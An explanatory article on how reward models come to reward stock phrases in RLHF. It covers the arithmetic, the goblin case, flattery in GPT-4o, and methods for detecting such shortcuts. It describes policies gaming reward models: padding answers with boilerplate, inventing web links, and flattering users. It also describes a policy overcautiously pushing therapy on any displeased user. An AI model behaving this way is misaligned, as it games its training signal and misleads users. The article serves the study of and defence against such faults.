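# Reward models that favour stock phrases: how the fault arises, how it is detected and how it is limited

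## What a reward model is and how a phrase earns reward

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number estimating how much a human rater would like the answer. Developers use reward models to train chat assistants, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict which answer they pick. Developers then train the assistant, which researchers call the policy, to produce answers that score higher.

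The reward model's score is only a stand-in for quality, and training pushes the policy towards whatever raises the score. Sometimes that is a stock phrase, a fixed or nearly fixed wording that turns up in answers to unrelated questions. Examples are "Hope this helps!" at the end of an answer and "As an AI, I provide objective analysis". The second is also boilerplate self-description, because the model is describing itself. A reward model is faulty if it gives extra credit for such a phrase when the phrase doesn't improve the answer. A policy trained against that reward model will repeat the phrase, and even a little extra credit can make it do so very often.

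### From pairs of answers to a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, with a label showing which one a rater chose. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They then use it to generate two answers to each of many prompts, and people pick the one they prefer. The reward model often starts as a copy of the same language model, with an extra layer that outputs a single number.

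The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then:

P(rater picks A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, and Rafailov and colleagues show that it does not change the best policy either. For a stock phrase, the relevant quantity is therefore how much higher an answer scores with the phrase than without it.

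Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all the pairs:

loss for one pair = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when the rejected answer leads by 2. Each training step therefore raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's, and the step is largest when the rejected answer leads by the most.

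That loss has no term for helpfulness or accuracy, so any feature of the text that predicts the label will lower it, including a surface feature that stands in for the quality raters were supposed to judge. Such a surface feature is called a shortcut. A stock phrase is an easy shortcut to learn because it is the same few words every time, whereas judging whether a legal argument holds up takes much more than matching words.

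A rater's choice between two answers carries information about a phrase such as "Hope this helps!" only when exactly one of the answers contains it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) makes this precise for a model agreeing with a user's false belief, but the argument works for any feature that an answer either has or lacks. When the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' behaviour, the average reward gap between answers with the feature and answers without it has the same sign as the average log-odds that the answer with the feature wins in pairs where only one answer has it.

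A phrase can win more than half of its comparisons and still have negative average log-odds. Suppose it wins 60% of the time in nine tenths of the mixed pairs but only 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, perhaps replies to someone in distress. Its overall win rate is 54%, but its average log-odds are −0.09, because the strong preference against it in that tenth outweighs the mild preference for it elsewhere. An ideal reward model would therefore penalise the phrase on average, and someone who only counted wins could miss this.

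### How the policy picks the phrase up

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy to raise its score, and they charge it for drifting away from where it started. The quantity to maximise is:

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model and is zero when the two are identical. The number β is the weight of this KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data, and because the policy can otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

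This problem has an exact solution. For each prompt x and answer y, the optimal policy π is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the starting model and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. So the optimal policy takes each answer the starting model might have given and multiplies its probability by an exponential of its reward. Everything that follows about phrases comes out of that exponential. A small β makes it steep.

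Developers can also use the reward model without further training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. Shapira and colleagues show that, much as in KL-penalised training, a feature becomes more common if it appears more often among the top-scoring answers than among answers in general, and that this effect grows with n.

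### A worked example

Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of the starting model's answers, and when only one answer in a pair has it, raters choose that answer 60% of the time. Suppose also that the answers are otherwise equal on average, and let b be the reward bonus for the phrase.

Fitting b is a tug of war. In the 60% of mixed pairs where the phrase won, the loss pushes b up with a force of 1 − σ(b). In the 40% where it lost, the loss pushes b down with a force of σ(b). The forces balance when σ(b) = 0.6, which gives

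b = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405

When a policy is trained with a KL weight of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the phrase by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58. The odds rise from 1:99 to about 58:99, so the phrase appears in roughly 37% of answers.

Raters who only mildly favoured the phrase have produced a policy that uses it in more than a third of its replies. They favoured it at odds of 1.5 to 1, and dividing the reward by a KL weight of 0.1 multiplies the phrase's original odds of appearing by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. The table shows the results for other preferences and KL weights, always starting from a phrase that appears in 1% of answers.

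| Raters choose the answer with the phrase | KL weight 1 | KL weight 0.5 | KL weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| 55% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 7.0% |
| 60% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% |
| 70% | 2.3% | 5.2% | 98% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) used these three weights in experiments in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, so none of them is unusual. Weights are only comparable between systems whose rewards have the same scale. Xiao and colleagues also describe the limiting case of no penalty, in which a preference of 51% against 49% is enough to make the policy give the majority's answer every time, even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly.

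A phrase's final frequency also depends on its starting frequency. A phrase that appears in 10% of the starting model's answers ends up in 87% of answers under the same bonus and a weight of 0.1. If the starting model never produces a phrase, its frequency stays at zero, because any multiple of zero is zero.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model does not prevent this, because it is smaller than the reward gained. Moving one phrase from 1% to 37% of answers adds about 1.04 units of KL, which at a weight of 0.1 is a penalty of 0.10, while the policy gains 0.145 in reward. The penalty measures how improbable the policy's answers have become under the starting model, and a short phrase that the model already used now and then is not very improbable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) makes the more general point that a very small but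 well-aimed change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

Unlike training, best-of-n puts a hard limit on how often a phrase can appear, because the system can only return a phrase that occurs in at least one of the n samples. A phrase with a 1% base rate can therefore reach at most 15% of answers when n is 16, and 47% when n is 64. Actual rates would be lower, because the other qualities that the reward model scores also affect which sample is chosen.

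All of this rests on the strong assumption that the phrase adds the same 0.405 to a proof, a recipe and a condolence letter, and that answers containing it are otherwise no better or worse than the rest. Real bonuses may vary with content. It follows from the results of Shapira and colleagues that, in general, the odds of the phrase appearing in an answer to a given prompt are multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) over answers with the phrase, divided by the same average over answers without it. Uneven bonuses change the outcome. If a phrase earns 0.81 on half of all prompts and nothing on the other half, its average bonus is still 0.405, but it ends up in 97% of answers to the first half and 1% of answers to the rest, for an overall rate of 49%.

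The formula also describes an ideal policy, one trained all the way to its optimum. Shapira and colleagues note that the standard training algorithm approximates this optimum when it runs nearly to convergence with a flexible enough network. The figure of 37% is best read as the value that the incentive pushes the policy towards, and a real run may well stop short of it.

Some evidence supports the direction of the prediction. Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, then scored the replies with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n made agreement more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the others, as the theory predicts. The experiment tested agreement rather than phrases, so it supports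 the mechanism but does not measure how often a phrase earns a bonus.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, dispenses with the reward model as a separate network. Rafailov and colleagues observed that the formula for the optimal policy can run backwards. Solved for the reward, it gives r = β ln(π/π₀) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Put that into the Bradley–Terry formula and the shared term cancels, which leaves a loss that involves only the policy's own probabilities:

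−ln σ( β ln[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β ln[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

The policy is thus its own implicit reward model, and it can still learn the shortcut. If raters choose the phrase 60% of the time in mixed pairs, the loss is lowest when the implicit bonus is 0.405, and with β at 0.1 that again means multiplying the odds by 58. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that methods of this family have this problem in practice, and that smaller models rely more on simple features when they extrapolate. The feature studied in that experiment was answer length. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and drift but did not remove the decline, and may have made it worse. The paper has no comparable measurement for phrases, though a fixed phrase is, if anything, a simpler feature than length.

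### Over-optimisation

A spreading phrase is one example of over-optimisation, in which a policy is trained against a reward model until the score still rises but real quality falls. Over-optimisation is difficult to study because measuring real quality takes a great many human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold reward.

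The gold score rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed the curve d(a − b·d) under best-of-n and d(a − b·ln d) under reinforcement learning, where a and b depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve on values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the result at 60,000. Larger reward models and more data gave higher gold scores and a gentler decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

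In these experiments, the KL penalty acted much like stopping the training early, and it did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. If it holds more widely, a heavier penalty will suppress a stock phrase mainly by limiting all the changes that training makes, including the useful ones.

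The spread of a stock phrase is not necessarily over-optimisation in the strict sense. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as a regime in which increasing the proxy reward strictly decreases the true reward. A policy that says "Hope this helps!" in a third of its answers may still be improving at everything else, so the phrase can spread well before overall quality peaks. A developer who watches only overall quality would have no reason to look for it.

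The gold-model experiment also could not show a bias that comes from the raters themselves. Gao and colleagues treat the gold model's labels as the truth, and they acknowledge that this leaves out any mismatch between what raters label and what people actually want. If raters favour the phrase, using it raises the gold score too.

### What counts as the fault

A 60% win rate for a phrase has more than one possible explanation, and the right repair depends on which one is true.

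Raters may like the phrase, choosing an answer that ends with a friendly line over an otherwise identical one 60% of the time. The bonus of 0.405 then accurately reflects their preference, and any fault lies in the raters' judgement or in the jump from a 60% preference to a policy that produces the line constantly. Xiao and colleagues attribute part of this distortion to the training objective, which combines the raters' preference with the starting model's existing tendencies, so better labels would not fix that part.

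Or raters may be indifferent to the phrase, which happens to accompany answers they like for other reasons. Suppose a stronger language model wrote some of the answers in the data and often ended them with "Hope this helps!". Raters choose its answers for their content, but the sign-off also predicts which answer wins. The reward model, which cannot judge content perfectly, learns to reward the sign-off, although the correct bonus is zero. Gao and colleagues call this pattern causal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their example, informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model learns to reward length, and the policy then writes longer answers that are no more informative.

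The reward model can also overstate a real preference or a real correlation. Raters might favour the phrase 55% of the time while the fitted model behaves as if the figure were 60%. With a KL weight of 0.1, that error raises the share of the policy's answers containing the phrase from 7% to 37%. Small datasets make such errors likely. If the phrase appears in 1% of answers and the two answers in a pair are independent, a set of 5,000 pairs contains only about 99 mixed ones, and in a sample of that size a true 60% will often show up as 55% or 65%. At 65%, the policy would use the phrase in 83% of its answers. A set of 100,000 pairs has nearly 2,000 mixed ones, so chance affects the estimate far less.

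More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and the policy's output alone doesn't show which ones apply. Lambert lists three possible errors in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: the reward model may be unable to fit people's preferences, it may overfit its training data, or the policy's training may go wrong. He describes it as an open research question which of these produces the familiar signs of over-optimisation.

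A reward model may favour one exact string, so that "Hope this helps!" earns a bonus while "I hope that was useful" earns none. Or it may favour a general manner, such as cheerfulness or caution, of which the string is just the most frequent example. Counting how often the phrase appears doesn't distinguish these cases, but they respond differently to repair. Deleting the string from the training data may be enough if only that string is rewarded, but if cheerfulness is rewarded, the model being trained will switch to another cheerful phrase. The arithmetic of the worked example also applies to a whole manner, which usually starts from a higher base rate. If 5% of answers already end with some kind of friendly wish, a uniform bonus of 0.405 raises that share to about 75%.

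Self-descriptions need more care than friendly closings because sometimes the answer should contain them. If a user asks whether a person is writing back, the model should answer that it is a program. If someone asks for a diagnosis from a photograph that the model cannot see, or for yesterday's share price when the model has no access to the news, a correct answer includes a sentence about what the model is and cannot do. A reward model should favour the sentence in these cases. Developers may also have given raters written instructions to prefer answers that identify themselves as coming from an AI. The preference then comes from the developers' policy, which one may disagree with, and not from a fault in the reward model.

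The fault begins when a phrase earns the bonus regardless of the question. "As an AI language model" before a recipe for lentil soup discloses nothing the reader needed. "As an AI, I provide objective analysis" is worse, because the rest of the answer may not be objective, and rewarding the claim gives the policy no incentive to make it so. As a workable test, a sentence is a disclosure if it would change what a sensible reader does with the answer, and boilerplate if it could be added to any answer without anyone noticing.

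### Early cases

The best-known examples are now old. In *Lecture 9* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert lists "As an AI language model…" and "Certainly!" as recurring signatures of over-optimised early chat models, along with hedging, repetition and excessive apology. He dates RLHF's reputation as a mere change of style to around 2023. The lecture does not report how much reward either phrase earned.

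Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had described a similar case in 2022. Its researchers were training a model to be harmless, using harmlessness labels from a language model instead of people. This feedback model read two answers together with one of 16 written principles and chose the less harmful answer. The reward model learned from about 183,000 pairs labelled in this way and about 135,000 comparisons in which people had judged helpfulness. When the researchers trained the policy for too long, it could become overly harsh, or it could add boilerplate reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to its replies to most of the hostile test prompts. One sample reply, to a question about whether white people are superior, firmly rejects the idea and then tells the questioner that they are valued exactly as they are.

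A reward model can learn to favour warm phrases even when the labels come from another model rather than from people. The labelling model can also favour such phrases, or favour answers that happen to contain them, and the reward model learns from its labels just as it would from human ones.

When Anthropic's feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its labels came out close to 0% or 100%, which correspond to very large reward differences under the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers found that the policy behaved better when they clamped the labels to between 40% and 60%. A label of 60% corresponds to a reward difference of 0.405, the same as the bonus in the worked example, so the clamp limits how much any single comparison can train the reward model to add. At a low KL weight, as the table shows, even a bonus of that size is enough to spread a phrase. The researchers also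 rewrote some principles to discourage over-reaction and used all 16 principles together when producing labels. They describe the benefits of the rewriting as a qualitative impression.

The cause of other verbal habits is less certain. Language models became notorious for overusing "delve" and "intricate". *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) recounts that the researchers Juzek and Ward found no evidence that the models' architecture, the method of sampling words or the raw training text was responsible. Their comparisons were consistent with a role for RLHF, but did not identify it as the cause. It is reasonable to suspect RLHF by elimination, but this does not show that a reward model scores a sentence higher because it contains "delve".

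The phrases change over time. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of what users say about ChatGPT, records complaints about answers that open with "Perfect", "Excellent", "Fantastic" or "Beautiful". These openers look more like one style worded several ways than a single memorised string. Users noticed them by reading the answers, without access to any reward model, and some compared releases to see whether the flattery had increased.

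## Noticing that a phrase is spreading in a model's answers

Users spotted ChatGPT's gushing openers by reading answers and comparing releases from memory. A developer can detect such phrases more reliably by counting how many responses contain each candidate phrase, comparing the counts between releases, and splitting them by product setting to see where the phrase is most common. Training records can then show which reward is higher when the phrase appears. OpenAI took roughly these steps after ChatGPT began mentioning goblins more often, and published its findings in April 2026.

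### Counting phrases

*Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the moment requires. Counting a phrase shows how often it recurs, but not whether the answers needed it. "Goblin", for instance, belongs in an answer about Dungeons & Dragons. Someone has to read a sample of the answers that contain the phrase and estimate how many would have been just as good without it.

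Counting the responses that contain a phrase at least once is more reliable than counting total occurrences, because a single story about a goblin king may use "goblin" fifty times. Answer length also affects the count. If a new release writes longer answers, almost every word will appear in more of them. For models that show their reasoning, Wu and colleagues advise treating the reasoning and the final answer separately, because a habitual opener in one is weak evidence about the other.

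A developer who doesn't yet have a list of candidates can build one by comparing the model's text with human text. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, compute this ratio for every word, two-word sequence and three-word sequence p:

ρ(p) = frequency of p in the model's text / frequency of p in human text

They generated 2,000 pieces of creative writing per model. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do, and the sequence "heart hammered ribs" 1,192 times as often (they delete small words such as "against" before counting sequences). Some models used the construction "It's not X, it's Y" 6.3 times as often as people do. The most overused phrases were similar within a family of models but varied between families, so a list made for one developer's models may not suit another's.

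This ratio needs some adapting for stock phrases. People almost never write "As an AI language model" about themselves, so the phrase will have a huge ratio even if the model rarely uses it. Deleting small words also turns "Hope this helps" into "hope helps". A high ratio doesn't show whether the cause is the raw training text, the fine-tuning examples or the reward. A suspicion about the reward can be tested by comparing the model with the version saved just before reward training, on the same prompts. If the phrase is far more common after reward training, something in that stage caused the increase.

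Detecting a change in how often a model uses a rare phrase takes a large sample. Suppose a phrase appears in 1 answer in 10,000 and the next release uses it 2.75 times as often. In 2,000 answers from each release, the expected counts are 0.2 and 0.55, and there is a 47% chance that the phrase appears in neither sample. In 100,000 answers from each, the expected counts are 10 and 27.5, a visible difference. Tracking many phrases also produces false alarms. If a developer tracks 10,000 phrases and none has really changed, a 5% significance threshold will flag about 500 of them, so the developer should count any flagged phrase again in fresh outputs.

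Outsiders who count phrases also have to know which model wrote the answers. Wu and colleagues record that on 25 September 2026 Xiaomi replaced MiMo-V2.6-Pro with a less repetitive version under the same name, so anyone who pooled answers from before and after that date would have mixed two models. Wu and colleagues also found few comparable measurements of verbal habits for the newest releases from any developer.

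### Where the goblins were

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes complaints, after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff then started checking for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included, and the check found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company found these increases only because one employee had spoken up, and it did not consider them especially alarming.

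Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which placed a written instruction before the conversation. The instruction for one personality, Nerdy, was to be an enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension "through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

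Those two percentages give the relative rates. Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives its rate as a multiple of the ChatGPT average:

Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

everything else: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34

Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did (26.7 / 0.34). OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly across settings.

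Part of that factor of 78 may come from the users. People who choose a nerdy assistant may ask more often about fantasy games, and they would get more mentions of goblins from any model. Running one fixed set of prompts under every personality would remove this difference in what users ask. The instruction to be playful could also have raised the rate without any effect from training, and OpenAI acknowledges that the prompt partially explained the quirk.

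The change over time suggests that training was the cause. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% (about 40-fold) under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default setting, and fell under Efficient and Professional. If the rest of ChatGPT's traffic changed roughly as the default setting did, Nerdy answers in GPT-5.2 mentioned goblins only about three times as often as other answers. This rough estimate suggests that playful instructions and game-loving users account for only a small part of the gap in GPT-5.4.

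### Which reward favoured them

During reinforcement learning, a model writes many outputs for the same task, and the training system scores each one, sometimes with several reward signals. Developers can use these records to find which signal favours a word. For each task, they separate the outputs that contain the word from those that don't, and compare the two groups' average reward from each signal. They compare outputs within the same task because other differences between tasks also affect the scores. If the word is "goblin", for example, a fantasy story is more likely to contain it than an answer to a tax question, and might score higher for unrelated reasons.

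OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to make this comparison for "goblin" and "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out from the other signals. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it scored outputs containing these words higher than outputs without them.

If there were no real preference, the figure should be near 50%. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of datasets, which the company does not give. The smallest number that can produce 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. If those datasets were independent, chance would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 3% of the time. With more datasets, chance would be an even less likely explanation. The percentage does not show the size of the bonus, and about a quarter of the datasets did not favour the creatures.

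The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the word. An output that mentions a goblin may also be funnier or livelier than one that doesn't, and a reward for playfulness ought to favour it. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* describes the compared answers as otherwise similar, but OpenAI claims only that they addressed the same problem. Separating the effect of the word from that of the liveliness would require editing the word out of an answer and scoring both versions.

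### Why the goblins outlived the Nerdy personality

The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet goblins were turning up in other answers too. OpenAI tested for transfer by tracking how often goblins appeared during training, with and without the prompt. The rate without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as the rate with it. It would have stayed flat if the model had learned to mention goblins only when told to be nerdy. Such transfer is plausible because the same network produces both kinds of answer, and adjusting it to make a word more likely after one prompt can easily make that word more likely after others.

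A parallel rise would also appear if some other reward or dataset were increasing mentions of goblins everywhere. Training a second copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would show whether transfer was the cause, but OpenAI does not report doing this and says that the evidence taken together suggests transfer. The figures from PC Gamer also seem to conflict with the claim of equal proportions, because they show a 40-fold rise under Nerdy and a 64% rise under the default setting. The claim is based on samples from a training run and PC Gamer's figures on public traffic from two releases, so they need not match. OpenAI does not explain the difference.

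The habit could also pass from one model to the next, because developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. Some of the playful outputs that earned a high reward mentioned goblins, and when such outputs became fine-tuning examples, the next model learned to mention them too. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

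In the worked example, a bonus of 0.405 and a KL weight of 0.1 took a phrase from 1% of answers to 37%. Suppose a tenth of the next model's fine-tuning examples come from that policy, and the rest still use the phrase 1% of the time. If the next model reproduces the phrase at the rate in its examples, it will start at 4.6%. Reward training with the same bonus would then raise the rate to about 74%. Without a bonus, the rate would stay at 4.6%, over four times the original.

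The search through the data also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. "Goblin" was evidently only the most conspicuous example of a broader manner of speaking. Filtering out that one word would have missed much of the pattern, but filtering out every mention of an animal would have deleted ordinary answers about frogs.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped after the retirement, but much of that drop can be explained without any change in the model. If the Nerdy users moved to other settings and saw goblins mentioned at the usual rate for those settings, total mentions would fall by about 66%.

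GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It launched without a Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even excluding GPT-5.4's Nerdy answers. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, so the company added an instruction there, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. PC Gamer calls this a band-aid that leaves the root cause alone. That is fair for GPT-5.5, whose weights kept the habit, but OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the data, which addresses the cause for models trained afterwards. OpenAI gives no measurement from such a model.

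### What OpenAI's account leaves out

The text of the post reports changes and shares but no absolute rates. If 1 response in 10,000 contained a goblin overall, the split between settings means about 1 in 375 did under Nerdy and 1 in 29,000 elsewhere, which few users would notice. If 1 in 100 did overall, the rates were 27% under Nerdy and 0.34% elsewhere, and a Nerdy user would have seen goblins daily. Both overall rates fit the published figures, which rule out only rates above about 3.7%, assuming at most one counted mention per response. At that rate, every Nerdy response would contain a goblin.

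OpenAI also gives no margins of error, though with ChatGPT's volume of traffic, chance probably has little effect on the counts. A change in what people ask is a more serious concern, since a popular new fantasy game could raise mentions of goblins without any change in the model. OpenAI does not say whether it adjusted for this.

The largest gap in OpenAI's account is the source of the reward signal. It may have been a reward model trained on people's choices, or a language model grading answers against a description of the personality. OpenAI says only that "we unknowingly gave particularly high rewards" for creature metaphors. eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* says that human reviewers had rewarded the metaphors, but OpenAI's post does not support this. The source affects the repair, because if people preferred the metaphors, their labels carry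 that preference and any reward model trained on them may learn it again. A grading model could have given the metaphors high scores without any human preference for them.

### Scoring the policy with a held-out reward model

Counting finds phrases that someone has listed or that stand out against a baseline. Developers can also check without a list by training a second reward model on separate data and looking for answers that it scores lower than the first model does.

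Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic ran this check in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split about 140,000 comparisons from human raters in half and trained a set of reward models on each half. They then trained policies against models from the "train" half and scored those policies with models from the "test" half. Because a reward model's scores have no fixed zero point, the researchers subtracted each model's average score on a common set of several thousand samples before comparing scores.

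The two scores agreed closely at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the train model rated the policy higher than the test model did. Bai and colleagues concluded that the policy had begun to exploit the train model, and that larger reward models were harder to exploit. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) attributes such exploitation partly to the policy's drift away from the fixed set of answers that the reward model learned from.

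Suppose the check is applied to a stock phrase that raters don't care about. In the train half, among pairs where only one answer has the phrase, that answer happens to win 60% of the time. The train model learns a bonus of 0.405 for the phrase, and the test model learns none. The policy then raises its use of the phrase from 1% to 37%, which adds 0.145 to its average score from the train model and nothing to its score from the test model. If raters really do choose the answer with the phrase in 60% of such pairs, both models learn the bonus and both scores rise together.

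| Why the train model rewards the phrase | Train model's bonus | Test model's bonus | Rise in train score | Rise in test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in one half of the data | 0.405 | 0 | 0.145 | 0 |
| A preference found in both halves | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.145 | 0.145 |

The gap between the scores reflects only the difference between the two bonuses, so whatever both models learned cancels out.

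Luck of this size mostly affects rare phrases. If a phrase appears in 0.1% of answers, half of a dataset like Anthropic's would contain only about 140 pairs in which just one answer uses it. Among a thousand phrases that rare, roughly ten would appear in the preferred answer in at least 60% of those pairs by luck alone. Training can teach the policy to use those ten, because it favours whatever scores well. A held-out reward model would probably not reward the same ones.

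Even then, the average score is not very sensitive. A gap of 0.145 corresponds to a predicted win rate of under 54%, and it could easily be hidden by other differences between the models. Computing the gap separately for answers with and without each candidate phrase helps. In the example of luck, the extra gap on answers containing the phrase is the full 0.405.

### Shortcuts that both halves share

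Bai and colleagues warn that their experiments are not conclusive, because the two reward models may fail in correlated ways. One reason to expect this is that at one stage about 20 crowdworkers had produced some 80% of the comparisons, so the same people's habits end up in both halves of the data unless the split keeps each worker's comparisons together. The researchers had told the workers that lying isn't helpful, yet the workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. If both halves contained this preference, both reward models would learn to favour links, and a policy that invented them would score well with the train model and the test model. The paper does not report testing this case.

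Stock advice is another likely example. Earlier in the project, many of the policies recommended therapy and professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to training too hard for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. They had collected the harmlessness data by asking workers to pick the more harmful answer, so the model could learn from it what to avoid but very little about how to reply well to a difficult message. If that data had been split in two, both halves would have been short of examples of good replies.

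A different measurement did point to the problem. The researchers compared the policy's harmlessness and helpfulness scores with the range of each in the preference data. Helpfulness scores fell within the usual range, but harmlessness scores were at the upper edge of theirs, where the reward model had seen few examples.

Lambert distinguishes overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training examples, from over-optimisation, in which it improves on the measured objective, even on held-out data, while that objective diverges from what users want. Splitting the data exposes chance patterns found in only one half, but it misses a stock phrase that raters consistently favour, or that consistently accompanies answers they like, because rewarding that phrase is part of the measured objective. An ensemble of reward models trained on the same raters' judgements has the same limitation.

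Close agreement between two reward models is therefore weak evidence that neither has a shortcut. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) ran a similar test with best-of-n sampling. It found little divergence on Anthropic's public preference data, but clear divergence on SHP, a dataset built from Reddit votes, once the system chose among about four responses. The low divergence on Anthropic's data could mean that the reward models were sound or that they had learned the same shortcuts.

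*Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) shows how the design of reward models can make them agree more closely. Its reward models combine scores that a language model assigns for a short list of qualities, and training sets only 14 coefficients. When two such models were fitted to separate sets of 10,000 comparisons, their scores stayed much closer together than those of two standard reward models, even when the models were used to choose among 256 answers. With so few coefficients, a reward model is less able to fit chance patterns in its training data. But if the language model that supplies the scores favours answers containing "Hope this helps!", both reward models will share that error.

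A developer can make the check stricter by splitting the data so that no rater contributes to both halves. This would expose a phrase favoured by one prolific rater, but not one that most raters like. Ideally, the reward models should also start from different pretrained models, since a shared starting model could give them the same bias before they are trained on any ratings.

Bai and colleagues regard fresh human votes as the rigorous test, though a slow and expensive one. They had crowdworkers compare versions of a policy saved at different points in training, and the reward model's scores considerably overestimated how much the workers preferred the later versions. A significant part of the discrepancy arose because the conversations differed from the training prompts, so even a large gap between scores and votes does not prove that the policy was exploiting the reward model.

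People comparing models can also prefer the faulty one. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Lambert recounts that the update had done well on offline benchmarks and that people comparing the old and new versions preferred the new one. Some expert testers had said that it "felt off", but none of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured flattery.

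## Testing whether a reward model rewards a given phrase

A developer who suspects that a reward model favours a phrase can test this by scoring the same answer with and without the phrase. The test needs no trained policy, so it can expose the fault before any assistant learns to overuse the phrase. It is hard to make two versions that differ only in the phrase, and to work out how much the phrase should change the score.

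### Why average scores mislead

An easier method is to score a large collection of answers, then compare the average score of those that contain the phrase with the average of those that don't. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) calls this the naive method and objects that the difference also includes the effects of whatever else tends to accompany the phrase.

Suppose two language models each wrote half of the answers. The stronger model's answers score 2.0 on average and the weaker model's score 1.0. The stronger model ends 30% of its answers with "Hope this helps!" and the weaker model ends 10% with it, but the phrase itself has no effect on the scores. Three quarters of the answers with the phrase then come from the stronger model, so they average 1.75, while the answers without it average 1.44. Comparing these averages would wrongly suggest that the phrase adds 0.31, and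 collecting more answers would not reduce the error. If the two models swapped their rates, the comparison would suggest a penalty of 0.31, which would hide a real bonus of the same size.

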